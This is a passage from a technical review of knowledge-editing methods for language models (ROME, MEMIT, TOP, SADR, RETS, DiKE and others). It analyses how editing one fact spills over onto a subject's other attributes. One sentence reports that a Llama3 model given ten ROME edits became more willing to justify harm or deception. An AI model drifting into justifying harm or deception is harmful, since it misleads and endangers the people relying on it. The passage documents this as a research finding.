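Even in the toy models, some of the edited subject's facts stay the same. Takahashi and colleagues looked for what distinguishes these from the facts that change, and their best-supported answer is how similar a fact's relation is to the edited relation. They measured this by comparing the model's vectors for the two relations. In all six models, the average similarity was higher for changed facts than for unchanged ones. It was 0.59 for changed facts and 0.49 for unchanged ones in the 6-layer model with even links, but the difference was smaller in the 24-layer model with uneven links, at 0.54 and 0.51.

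This fits the derivation for ROME if similar relations have overlapping readout directions, which seems likely. Editing Messi's club might then be more likely to change the model's answer about his league than its answer about his mother's name. But the differences are averages, and most are modest, so relation similarity would be a poor predictor of whether any single fact changes.

Takahashi and colleagues report two further differences between changed and unchanged facts, but both are weaker than they look. They say the objects of changed facts lie in denser regions of the model's vector space, but the difference is reversed in one of the six models and tiny in another (0.6236 against 0.6220). They also find that changed facts have more "distorted" representations. They measure distortion by dividing how far the edit moves a fact's final vector by how far it moves the subject's vector.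 The second distance is the same for all facts about a subject under a given edit, so the measure mostly reflects how far each fact's final vector moved, and a fact whose answer changed will naturally tend to score higher.

The size of the added vector does not fully explain which answers change either. In the 6-layer model with even links, the added vector was on average about five times as large for facts that shared the subject as for facts that shared only the relation (19.2 against 3.8). In the 24-layer model with uneven links, the averages were much closer (5.9 and 4.7), yet the model kept only 17% of the facts that shared the subject and nearly all of those that shared only the relation. Something besides size must also affect which answers change, probably how much the vector overlaps with what the later layers read out.

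They also found that when some subjects had more links than others, edits to subjects with many facts reduced the model's overall accuracy more. The rank correlations between the number of links and the loss of accuracy were 0.82 to 0.94. Much of this could be because a subject with 40 facts has more answers to lose than a subject with 4. The effect still matters in practice, because the famous people and large countries that editors are likely to want to update also have the most other facts at risk.

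### Results on LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which are newer than GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2. They used MEMIT to make 100 single edits to facts about well-known entities from RippleEdits, a benchmark for the wider consequences of edits. The benchmark's relation-specificity test checks whether the model's answers about the subject's other relations stay the same (*The Anatomy of an Edit*, 2026). MEMIT scored 0.65 on LLaMA-3 and 0.41 on Qwen2.5.

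LLaMA-3 scored clearly better than Qwen2.5, but the two scores cover different sets of edits. Park and Jo first checked whether the model had adopted the new fact, and scored only the edits that passed. On Qwen2.5, 99% of edits passed, compared with only 44% on LLaMA-3. The edits that failed on LLaMA-3 may have involved harder entities, or ones whose other attributes would have changed more. Park and Jo warn against comparing the models for this reason.

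The Qwen2.5 figure is the more useful of the two because it covers almost every edit attempted: MEMIT inserted the new fact nearly every time. The edited model passed only 41% of the checks on the subject's other relations. The match with ROME's 41.1 on GPT-2 XL means little because the two tests use different questions and scoring rules. The Qwen2.5 result shows that spill-over from subject-token edits is still severe on a much newer model.

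Park and Jo also edited two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, whose bidirectional attention could make an edit more selective. Their relation-specificity scores were somewhat higher, ranging from 0.51 to 0.73. But with the basic form of MEMIT, only 18% of edits to LLaDA and 20% of edits to Dream passed the initial check. With an improved version, 58% passed for LLaDA, which scored 0.73, and 70% passed for Dream, which scored 0.51. Differences in which edits passed could easily explain score differences of this size, so the experiment doesn't show whether bidirectional attention protects other attributes.

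### Changes to entities that nobody edited

All of these tests use a list of questions chosen in advance. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) tried to find side effects without deciding beforehand which ones to look for. They applied ten ROME edits in sequence to Llama3-8B, using facts from zsRE, and compared the original and edited models' responses to a broad range of prompts.

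The method groups similar prompts and collects responses from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a description of how the two models differ. A second language model scores how well each of a set of new responses fits the description, without being told which model wrote them. The description counts as validated if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

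One set of prompts came from BOLD, a dataset for studying stereotypes in generated text. On average, 37 of the 50 descriptions for this set passed validation. Only 25 of 50 passed when the researchers compared a Llama 3.1 model with a version retrained on a large collection of reasoning traces, presumably a far bigger change than ten edits.

In one group of BOLD prompts, the original model mostly presented people as entertainers, while the edited model often presented them as political figures with links to the USSR or Albania. Other responses shifted towards Belarus and human-rights politics. One of the ten edits had Tirana, Albania's capital, as its new object, and Pope and colleagues suspect that material from the edits leaked into unrelated text. They also report that the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception. There was almost no change on a conventional test that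 compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token for statements about personality and values.

The method is good at detecting that two models differ, but less reliable at describing how. A validated description only has to help tell the models apart, so parts of it can be wrong. For the edited model on BOLD, the average discrimination score (AUC) was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Given a random response from each model, the second language model's scores put the two in the right order about 71% of the time, so the difference is real but many responses don't show it.

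The edits involved other subjects and other relations, so neither subject specificity nor relation specificity covers the changes to these entertainers' professions. Under ROME's update formula, a single edit should have little effect on a subject whose key is dissimilar to the edited subject's. Ten edits to the same matrix could have a larger combined effect, and a small effect has more chances to change the output in a longer text. Pope and colleagues tested only the ten edits together, so it is unclear whether one edit would have been enough.

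## Can a better-designed edit avoid the spill-over?

Spill-over has so far been measured mostly in ROME and related methods, so it may reflect how these methods choose their edits rather than how the model stores facts. One way to test this is to change one part of the method at a time and see whether more of the subject's other attributes are preserved.

A more careful update formula makes little difference. AlphaEdit (2024) limits the weight change to directions that the keys of preserved facts hardly use. But the subject's other facts share the edited key, so AlphaEdit can't protect them this way. *Unveiling and Eliminating the Shortcut Learning for Locate-Then-Edit Knowledge Editing* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a relation specificity of 41.2 for AlphaEdit and 45.7 for ROME on GPT-2 XL, and 65.0 for AlphaEdit and 70.7 for ROME on Qwen2.5-7B.

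### A value that over-learns the subject

Liu and colleagues attribute the spill-over to ROME's search for the new value, $v_*$. They call the problem shortcut learning, a general term for a model or optimiser meeting its objective in an easy but unintended way. Here the shortcut is to tie "German" to Messi so strongly that the relation in the prompt hardly matters.

They first measured how sensitive ROME's loss is to small changes in the vector at each token, in the layers above the edit. Over 100 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the loss was most sensitive at the last token of the subject and the last token of the relation ("is" in "Lionel Messi's native language is"). They then ran causal tracing before and after each edit, and calculated the log ratio of an MLP output's effect on the new answer after the edit to its effect on the old answer before the edit. In GPT-J, this log ratio reached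 4.6 at the end of the subject and 2.2 at the end of the relation. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 4.4 and 2.5.

This is weaker evidence for a shortcut than it looks, because ROME writes its change into the MLP output at the end of the name. We would expect that output to matter more after any successful edit, including one that did not change the model's answer about Messi's club.

Their remedy, TOP (short for two-stage optimisation process), is more informative. It keeps ROME's key and update formula but looks for the value differently. The aim is a value $v$ that makes both the new object and a suitable vector at the end of the relation, $h_r$, likely:

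$$P[o^*, h_r \mid v] \approx P[o^* \mid h_r]\;P[h_r \mid v]$$

Each factor gets its own stage. TOP first leaves the name alone and searches for a vector $h_r^*$ at the last relation token, in a layer above the edited one, that makes the model predict "German". It then searches for a value at the name that makes the model produce this vector:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \lVert h_r(v) - h_r^* \rVert$$

The approximation assumes that once $h_r$ is known, the value at the name has no further effect on the answer. That is doubtful, since later layers can still attend to the name directly. But the second stage sets a stricter target than ROME. Any value that makes "German" likely after the language prompt will do for ROME, while TOP requires one that produces a particular vector there. This may rule out many values that would also push "German" into answers about Messi's club.

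The table gives results for 2,000 single edits per model. ROME's scores on GPT-2 XL differ somewhat from those in *Relation Also Knows*, which tested 10,000 edits.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.8 | 88.5 | 75.4 | 45.7 |
| | MEMIT | 94.0 | 79.3 | 76.4 | 61.5 |
| | TOP | 98.7 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 72.2 |
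| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 52.8 |
| | MEMIT | 100.0 | 95.2 | 81.1 | 66.8 |
| | TOP | 99.6 | 82.4 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| | MEMIT | 100.0 | 95.5 | 79.8 | 66.7 |
| | TOP | 99.5 | 74.0 | 83.4 | 84.5 |

TOP's relation specificity is 27 to 31 points higher than ROME's on all three models. TOP uses the same kind of key as ROME, so the whole vector is still added when the model is asked about Messi's club. The improvement must therefore come from adding a different vector, as in the worked example, where edit A kept Messi at Inter Miami and edit B did not. This means the attributes don't have to change together.

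However, TOP's edits also carry over to fewer paraphrases, which could account for some of the improvement. It can't explain all of the improvement on GPT-2 XL, where TOP and MEMIT do about equally well on paraphrases, yet TOP is 10.7 points better on relation specificity and succeeds more often on the edited prompt. The same comparison isn't possible on GPT-J and Qwen2.5-14B, because TOP does much worse than MEMIT on paraphrases there.

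Some of TOP's selectivity seems to come from overfitting. When Liu and colleagues varied the layer at which they set $h_r^*$, paraphrase scores and relation specificity moved in opposite directions, which they attribute to overfitting to the relation's exact words. On zsRE, where the prompts are full questions, TOP inserted only 87.1% of facts into GPT-J, compared with 99.9% for ROME. Liu and colleagues suspect that the last token of a question, often a question mark, contains too little information about the relation.

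Their second round of causal tracing also complicates the idea that ROME neglects the relation. After TOP edits to GPT-J, the log ratio at the relation fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The two ratios are closer only because the subject's fell further, to 2.0. TOP may therefore mainly make the change at the subject less dominant, rather than teach the model more about the relation.

Editing many facts at once makes the spill-over worse. With batches of 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's relation specificity was 28.7, less than half its score for single edits. TOP's relation specificity was higher, at 61.5, but its efficacy dropped to 83.9.

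### Heads that attend too strongly to the edited name

The worked example treated the later layers as fixed readouts, but an edit can also change what they read. The vector at "Messi" affects both how much attention a head gives that token and what the head copies from it. An optimiser trying to make the model predict "German" at the end of the prompt can increase both the attention and the amount of "German" copied. A head that gave "Messi" little attention in questions about his club may then attend to it and copy "German" into the answer.

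Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, call this attention drift. They tested it with 1,683 edits from CounterFact and a dataset of popular Wikipedia entities, and used GPT-4 to filter out relations that the edit might reasonably affect. Their relation score is the share of prompts on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the new object. Even an unedited model scores below 100, because the true answers come from the dataset, not the model. GPT-J scored 79.7 before editing and 11.9 after editing with ROME. On prompts about other relations, the edited model gave the new object an average probability of 48.4% and the true answer 3.3%.

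The more the attention at the last token had changed, the more likely the wrong answer was, with a correlation of 0.62 for questions about other relations. The length of the edited subject vector and its distance from the original each had a correlation of only 0.31. Attention drift towards the subject's last token also predicted the error better than drift towards the other tokens did (0.53 against 0.42).

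To test whether attention played a causal role, they saved the unedited model's attention weights and put them into the edited model, ten layers at a time. They tested questions about other relations, and questions about another subject that came right after a statement of the edited fact. In the most effective layers, the probability of the wrong new object fell by 54.0% in one test and 89.6% in the other, and the probability of the correct answer rose in both. This is evidence against the edit having erased the correct answers, since at least some of them were still available once the heads attended to the prompt normally.

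The remedy, selective attention drift restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to ROME's objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\sum_{(l,h)\,\in\,H_j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(A_{l,h}(x_j+p)\,\|\,A^{z}_{l,h}(x_j+p)\big)$$

Here $A_{l,h}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ distributes over the prompt from its last token, and $A^{z}_{l,h}$ is the same attention with the trial vector $z$ in place. The set $H_j$ contains only heads that attend to the subject's last token more strongly than any head in that layer did before the edit. Restricting only these heads worked better than restricting every head, both for inserting the new fact and for preserving other facts. The penalty uses only the prompt for the edited fact, so it doesn't require a list of other facts to protect.

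Wang and colleagues tried it on five models. The table shows their results with ROME.

| Model | Parameters | Relation score, unedited | Relation score, ROME | Relation score, ROME + SADR | Paraphrases, ROME | Paraphrases, ROME + SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 85.7 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 91.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 92.7 | 29.4 | 47.7 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
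| Llama 2 | 13B | 94.9 | 34.9 | 56.3 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20B | 83.8 | 15.1 | 34.9 | 98.8 | 96.1 |

The penalty raises the relation score on every model, but it also weakens the edits. The average probability of the new object on paraphrases fell from 76.9% to 53.7% on GPT-J and from 64.1% to 47.0% on Llama 3. Paraphrase scores fell by only about 1 to 3 points, but they only measure whether the new object is more probable than the old one. A weaker edit would do less damage anyway, which may explain some of the improvement in the relation score.

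That probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On GPT-J, the researchers also varied the learning rate, the number of optimisation steps and the weight of the essence-drift term, all of which can make an ordinary ROME edit weaker. At the same edit strength, SADR spared more of the other facts than any of these adjustments did.

Even with SADR, most of the damage remains. On Llama 3, the average probability of the correct answer about another relation fell from 27.0% before editing to 7.0% after ROME, and to 10.5% after ROME with SADR. Wang and colleagues suggest that edits may also erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. If so, some of the remaining damage could come from the information the attention heads copy, which limiting attention would not repair.

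The same experiments also make MEND weaker evidence against the strong bundle. When Wang and colleagues tested MEND on GPT-J, its edits carried over to 92.3% of paraphrases, far more than in *Relation Also Knows*, but its relation score was only 24.5, or 39.7 with the attention penalty. The tests differ, but MEND probably left the other relations intact in *Relation Also Knows* only because its edits rarely carried over to paraphrases there.

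### Does later work support the attention account?

*The Anatomy of an Edit* measures how much adding each attention or MLP output to the model's running sum raises the log-probability of a chosen word. It compares these contributions before and after editing GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing (which puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt and leaves the weights alone). With all four methods, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP outputs together suppressed the old one.

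These results support the part of the attention account that says attention delivers the new answer to the end of the prompt, even though ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights. But they don't show that the heads attend to the name too strongly. A head's output can favour "German" because the head gives more weight to "Messi", or because it gives the usual weight to a vector that now contains "German". The analysis also covers only prompts about the edited fact, not the subject's other relations. In-context editing produced the same pattern, so attention may be the usual route for a new answer rather than a sign of a bad edit.

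The same paper presents an editor, MEGA, that adjusts activations along this route while the model runs. It inserted most of the facts about well-known entities, but its relation specificity was only 0.32 on GPT-2 XL and 0.33 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.27 and 0.53 for ROME. Acting on the attention route is therefore not enough to protect the other relations. This is not a fair test of SADR, though, because MEGA pushes activations towards the new answer, while SADR is meant to keep attention as it was.

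*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes over-attention as the main mechanism that makes edits work, which more directly challenges the idea that it is a removable fault. A single mask that blocks certain weights undid more than 80% of the edits used to find it and 70% of others. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME could not work around it, and its success rate fell. If this is right, an editing method that removed all the extra attention would often remove the edit too, which fits the lower paraphrase probabilities under SADR.

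Some edits seem to need the extra attention more than others. In a test with 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, Wang and colleagues stopped ROME's optimiser from using gradients through the attention weights, so that it could directly optimise only what the heads copy. About half of the edits still gave the new object a probability above 95%. Among these, 91.0% of paraphrases worked, compared with 100% for ordinary ROME. Among the rest, the edit succeeded on its own prompt only 71.4% of the time, compared with 98.4% for ordinary ROME. The results suggest that the optimiser often increases attention when the edit doesn't require it. They don't show that any edit works without drift, because the attention weights could still change as a by-product.

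### Editing after the model has processed the relation

TOP and SADR both leave the edit at the end of the name, before the model has processed the question. *Relation Also Knows* proposes RETS (relation-focused editing with subject constraints), which moves the edit to the last token of the relation, in a middle-late layer. That token can attend to both the name and the relation, so its key can differ between a question about Messi's language and one about his club.

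The researchers chose this position by causal tracing, adding noise to the relation's words. Averaged across layers, the effect at the last relation token was 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J. The effect at every other position was at most 0.06. The last relation token also had the largest effect in Llama-2-7B, but it was only 0.06 points.

The paper treats the Llama-2 result as the same trend. The ranking is indeed the same, but an effect this small gives little reason to choose the position. It could mean that the answer hardly depends on any one output there, or that the noise did little harm to begin with. Even the larger effects in the GPT models are less surprising than they look, because the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where restoring a late output is likely to help wherever the model stores the fact. (An earlier attempt by Li, Chen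 and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, pointed to an early layer instead, but editing there barely improved on ROME.)

RETS edits layer 36 of GPT-2 XL because, by that layer, the vector at this token seems to contain candidate answers to the question. The researchers collected 200 possible answers for each relation from Wikidata and measured what share of the vector's 50 highest-scoring tokens were on the list. The share rose until about layer 36 and then levelled off. For the prompt "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of", the top ten tokens at layer 35 include "English", "Arabic", "Spanish" and "Hindi".

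The search for the new value works as in ROME, but the key now comes from the whole prompt. The update also includes a constraint to protect other subjects. It changes the layer's output for a key $k$ by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top (C + K_rK_r^\top)^{-1} k}{k_*^\top (C + K_rK_r^\top)^{-1} k_*}$$

The formula differs from ROME's only in the added term $K_rK_r^\top$. The columns of $K_r$ are last-token keys from 20,000 CounterFact prompts, and the term steers the update away from the directions of these keys.

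| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| | RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| | RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| | RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| | RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |

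On GPT-2 XL, RETS nearly doubles ROME's relation specificity but scores about 25 points lower on paraphrases. Without the constraint, it also seriously damages facts about other subjects. An edit that makes Messi a native German speaker would then often do the same for other people, because the edited key represents "native language" more than it represents Messi.

Moving the edit from the end of the subject's name to the last relation token, as RETS does, has largely exchanged one kind of spill-over for another, because keys at that token distinguish subjects poorly. Their average cosine similarity is 0.54 between prompts that share the relation but concern different subjects, and only 0.39 between paraphrases of the same fact. The paraphrases should have the more similar keys, since the edit should reach them and miss the other subjects. Keys at the end of the name come much closer to this.

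The constraint reduces the new problem but makes the text less fluent. On GPT-2 XL, it lowered the fluency score, which falls when text becomes repetitive, from 626.1 to 577.4. The gain in subject specificity may also be somewhat overstated, because the constraint uses prompts from the same dataset as the test. The same trade-off appears in newer models. On Qwen2.5-14B, Liu and colleagues found that RETS had a relation specificity of 83.2, but it inserted the fact 92.0% of the time and the edit carried over to only 73.3% of paraphrases.

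RETS often changes one answer about Messi without changing the others, which is evidence against the strong bundle hypothesis if that hypothesis is about the model's answers. But RETS doesn't change the vector at the end of his name. That vector may still contain "Spanish" along with his other attributes, and the edit may override "Spanish" only when someone asks about his language in roughly the right words. So RETS could work even if the attributes are inseparable inside the subject representation.

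TOP is better evidence on that point because it changes the subject representation itself and still leaves more of the other attributes unchanged than ROME or MEMIT. But it doesn't identify which part of the representation holds which attribute. Methods like *SUIT* (2025) try to do this by splitting the subject's key into features and changing only those that match the target attribute.

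## Can attributes be separated inside the subject representation?

An editor may want to change Messi's native language and his club at the same time. Both edits use the same key, so a single value has to make the model answer "German" when asked about his language and "Barcelona" when asked about his club. The editor could not set these answers independently if the strong form of the shared bundle were right. Under the weak form, a suitable value should exist, though the editor may have to search for it.

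### Several edits to one subject

CounterFact is a poor test of whether a subject's attributes can be separated because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* introduced S2RKE, a benchmark with 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject, covering 43 relations. The researchers ran six editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, and compared edits to a single subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and a method that edits individual neurons did about equally well in both cases, but they were weaker editors to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall.

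A second experiment varied only whether the first and last edits in a series concerned the same subject. When they shared a subject, the first edit scored much lower at the end of the series, so the later edit had damaged the earlier one. This is ordinary spill-over, because once an edit has made Messi a native German speaker, that is another of his attributes, and nothing in the objective for a later edit to his club preserves it.

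MEMIT can also make all the edits in one batch, and then none of them comes last. But they still interfere, because a matrix can return only one value per key. If $n$ edits share the key $k_*$ and want the values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, MEMIT's update for one layer gives

$$\hat{W}k_* - Wk_* = (\bar{v} - Wk_*)\,\frac{na}{1+na}, \qquad a = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average of the $n$ values. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding $(4, 0)$ to Messi's value of $(-2, 1)$ makes his language German, and adding $(0, -2)$ makes his club Barcelona. MEMIT would add roughly the average of the two, $(2, -1)$. The new value would be about $(0, 0)$, which settles neither question. Adding the sum, $(4, -2)$, would make both edits work.

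### One value for every relation

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, fix this by searching for a single value that serves all the edits to a subject:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v[o_j \mid s, r_j]$$

The rest of MEMIT stays the same. The test set has 100 facts about real people from Wikidata, each with a different relation and with the subject replaced by "John Smith". The comparison set has the same relations and objects, but each fact has a different name as its subject. The table shows the share of facts that the edited model got right.

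| Model | MEMIT, 100 names | MEMIT, one name | MEMIT-Merge, one name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

With smaller batches, MEMIT-Merge still succeeded more than 90% of the time when MEMIT's success rate had dropped to about 50%. With 100 facts, one vector at the end of the name let Llama-3 answer 71 different questions correctly. The facts were unrelated and came from different people, so this is good evidence that one vector can carry many independently chosen attributes.

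It is weaker evidence about the attributes a model already stores. "John Smith" is such a common name that the model probably holds few settled facts about him, so an edit has little to damage. The specificity test also leaves out his unedited relations, since it checks only the capital of America or the edited relation for someone else.

Dong and colleagues also measured the distance between keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For prompts of the form "John Smith's father is", the distance between keys for different relations is exactly zero. For "The name of the father of John Smith is", the average distance is 10.5, compared with 26.2 for different people. So the relation affects the key when it comes before the subject, and edits in a MEMIT batch interfere less with each other as their keys move apart.

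### Perpendicular updates on Qwen2.5

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues ask why edits made with MEMIT-Merge often fail when a user asks for the fact in a question or an instruction. In 200 samples from S2RKE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found that a subject's key changes little between statements, questions and instructions, so the keys are not the main problem.

The values are more fragile. The gradients that move a subject's value towards new objects for different relations are nearly perpendicular, and a value used for several facts tolerates noise only up to a length of about 23, compared with 93 for a value used for one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the scale is different, the limit dropped from 10.2 for one fact to 1.7 for several.

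Rewording the prompt moved the edited layer's output by about 26.1 on Qwen2.5, which is more than a joint edit tolerates. Much of this movement comes from the inverse covariance matrix in MEMIT's update, which amplifies small differences between keys. Replacing that matrix with the identity matrix reduced the movement to 17.4. Liu and colleagues built an editor, RoSE, on this finding, and it also averages the gradients over eight phrasings of each fact. RoSE raised the success rate on instruction-style questions from 75.5% to 86.7% on Qwen2.5 and from 75.1% to 87.3% on Llama-3.1.

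When two gradients are perpendicular, a small step along one leaves the other objective almost unchanged. They would conflict if they pointed in opposite directions. This counts against Liu and colleagues' explanation of the narrow tolerance, which treats the perpendicular gradients as a conflict between relations. In the worked example, the sum $(4, -2)$ works for both edits because the language and club directions are perpendicular. A joint value may be more fragile simply because noise can disrupt any of several predictions, and because an optimiser that favours short vectors leaves less margin for each one.

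The gradients therefore support the weak form of the bundle, but only for updates. They show that an editor can push Messi's value towards "German" without pushing it towards or away from "Barcelona", but not where the value holds "Spanish" and "Inter Miami" or whether those two overlap. The directions may also differ just because the new words differ, and in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular.

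Liu and colleagues interpret the wide tolerance of a single edit as overfitting, much like the shortcut that TOP is meant to prevent. The optimiser can't take this shortcut when one value has to produce several different answers about Messi, but the objective still doesn't protect any attribute that the editor leaves out.

Two different subjects can also have partly similar keys. The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a similarity of about 0.5. With both MEMIT-Merge and RoSE, after an edit that credited Elon Musk with releasing the iPhone 16, the model also named him as the one who released the iPhone 11.

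### DiKE splits the subject vector in two

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, try to separate the attribute they want to edit from the rest before editing it. Their method, DiKE, trains a small network in advance and uses it for all later edits. The network takes the subject vector $h_s$ and the vector $h_r$ from the last token of the prompt, and produces two vectors:

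$$z^r = f(W_1h_s + W_2h_r), \qquad z^u = f(W_3h_s + W_4h_r)$$

The function $f$ is a standard nonlinear activation. For a prompt about Messi's language, $z^r$ should encode his language and $z^u$ should encode his other attributes. The network then rebuilds the subject vector as $\hat{h}_s = W_5z^r + W_6z^u$.

Its training combines three losses:

- The disentangling loss pulls both parts towards the subject vector and pushes them away from each other.
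- The constraint loss puts each part into the language model in place of the subject vector. With $z^r$ in place, the model should answer "Spanish" to the language question. With $z^u$ in place, it should answer questions about his other attributes correctly.
- The reconstruction loss keeps $\hat{h}_s$ close to $h_s$.

None of these directly penalises $z^u$ for containing "Spanish" too, so the split may be incomplete.

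To make an edit, DiKE looks for a change $\delta$ to $z^r$ that makes the model predict "German", and leaves $z^u$ alone. It then converts the rebuilt vector into a target value and writes it into the weights with a modified version of MEMIT's update:

$$\hat{W} = W + (W_3^\top W_3 + I)^{-1}\,\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$$

The matrix in front shrinks the parts of the added vector that $W_3$ responds to, because those parts would change $z^u$. The key plays the same role as in MEMIT, so any protection has to come from the added vector.

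Zhang and colleagues built FINE-KED, a test set that checks the edited subject's other relations. The table shows how often edits worked and the average score on these other relations. MEMIT-C is a version of MEMIT that also receives some of the subject's other facts as constraints.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 20.4 | 65.8 |
| | MEMIT | 90.8 | 49.6 |
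| | MEMIT-C | 91.0 | 49.8 |
| | DiKE | 97.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-J | None | 21.7 | 87.6 |
| | MEMIT | 99.9 | 59.7 |
| | MEMIT-C | 99.8 | 65.9 |
| | DiKE | 99.1 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 23.9 | 80.9 |
| | MEMIT | 98.7 | 61.5 |
| | MEMIT-C | 97.2 | 66.3 |
| | DiKE | 99.1 | 70.6 |

DiKE avoids between a third and a half of the damage that MEMIT does. On Llama-3, for example, the drop is 19.4 points with MEMIT and 10.3 with DiKE. Weaker edits probably don't explain this gain, because DiKE's edits carry over to paraphrases about as well as MEMIT's do. On CounterFact, DiKE's paraphrase score on Llama-3 was 96.6 and MEMIT's was 94.6. Edits made with TOP and RETS, by contrast, failed on many paraphrases. When Zhang and colleagues made up to eight edits to one subject at once, DiKE also preserved more of the other relations than the methods they compared it with, and on most of the models nearly all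 of its edits worked.

They also sorted the other relations into easy, middle and hard groups by their similarity to the edited relation, with the most similar in the hard group. On all three models, MEMIT scored lowest on the middle group, not the hard one, which is another sign that relation similarity is a poor guide to which facts an edit will change.

DiKE's results are good evidence that better values exist, but it is doubtful that the network has located each attribute. DiKE changes the rebuilt vector by $W_5\delta$, and both $W_3$ and $W_5$ are the same for every relation. Zhang and colleagues drop the activation function to derive the update, which makes the term with $h_r$ cancel out. An edit to Messi's language is therefore subject to the same restrictions as an edit to his club, and the relation matters mainly through the prompt that the search uses. The network may have learned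 which changes to a subject vector are harmful in general, without learning to distinguish Messi's language from his club.

### Reading an attribute with a linear map

Editing tests both whether attributes are separable and whether the method is good enough to separate them, so it is hard to tell why an edit fails. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by working directly with the subject vector instead of changing the weights.

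Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a model gets from the subject vector to the object. Everything between the two is a complicated nonlinear computation, but they tried to replace it with one matrix and one constant vector per relation:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the subject vector from a middle layer, and the output should be close to the final vector, from which the model predicts the object. $W_r$ measures how the final vector responds to small changes in $s$, averaged over eight example subjects. It wasn't trained to give correct answers. This average underestimates the size of the response, and the scalar $\beta$ corrects for that.

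The linear map is faithful if it predicts the same first word as the full model for new subjects. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations on GPT models and LLaMA-13B, and the map matched the model on a majority of subjects for 48% of the relations. It did much worse when they applied it to the name's input embedding, so the early layers must add something that the name alone doesn't contain. For some relations, such as a company's CEO, the model often gave the right answer but the map could not recover it.

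The map also works in reverse. To make Miles Davis a guitarist instead of a trumpeter, Hernandez and colleagues calculated the change to his vector that should move the output from "trumpet" to "guitar":

$$\Delta s = W_r^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $W_r^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W_r$, and $o$ and $o'$ are the output vectors for the two instruments. They count the change as a success if the model now predicts "guitar". This shows that the map describes something the model uses, but it doesn't test whether Davis keeps his birthplace.

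For relations that work this way, the subject vector looks much like the sum in the weak form of the bundle, with a separate readout for each attribute. But these readouts can still overlap, as in the version of the worked example where edit A accidentally changed Messi's club.

Some attributes are more available in the subject vector than others. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* repeated the analysis on the newer OLMo-3-7B. The linear map's output matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The paper then tested whether these differences could be predicted from the subject alone. It used the prompt "{subject} is known for" to estimate which words the subject vector makes likely, and ranked the model's answer for each relation among them. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with how well the linear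 map worked.

They conclude that linear decoding depends largely on how prominent an attribute already is in the subject vector. Prominence explains a lot of the variation, but the number of possible answers also matters. A map can do well on gender, which has two possible answers in this case, even if gender is not prominent, but it will usually fail on a person's father, where there are hundreds of possible names. Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. For people's universities, the model's first word was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects.

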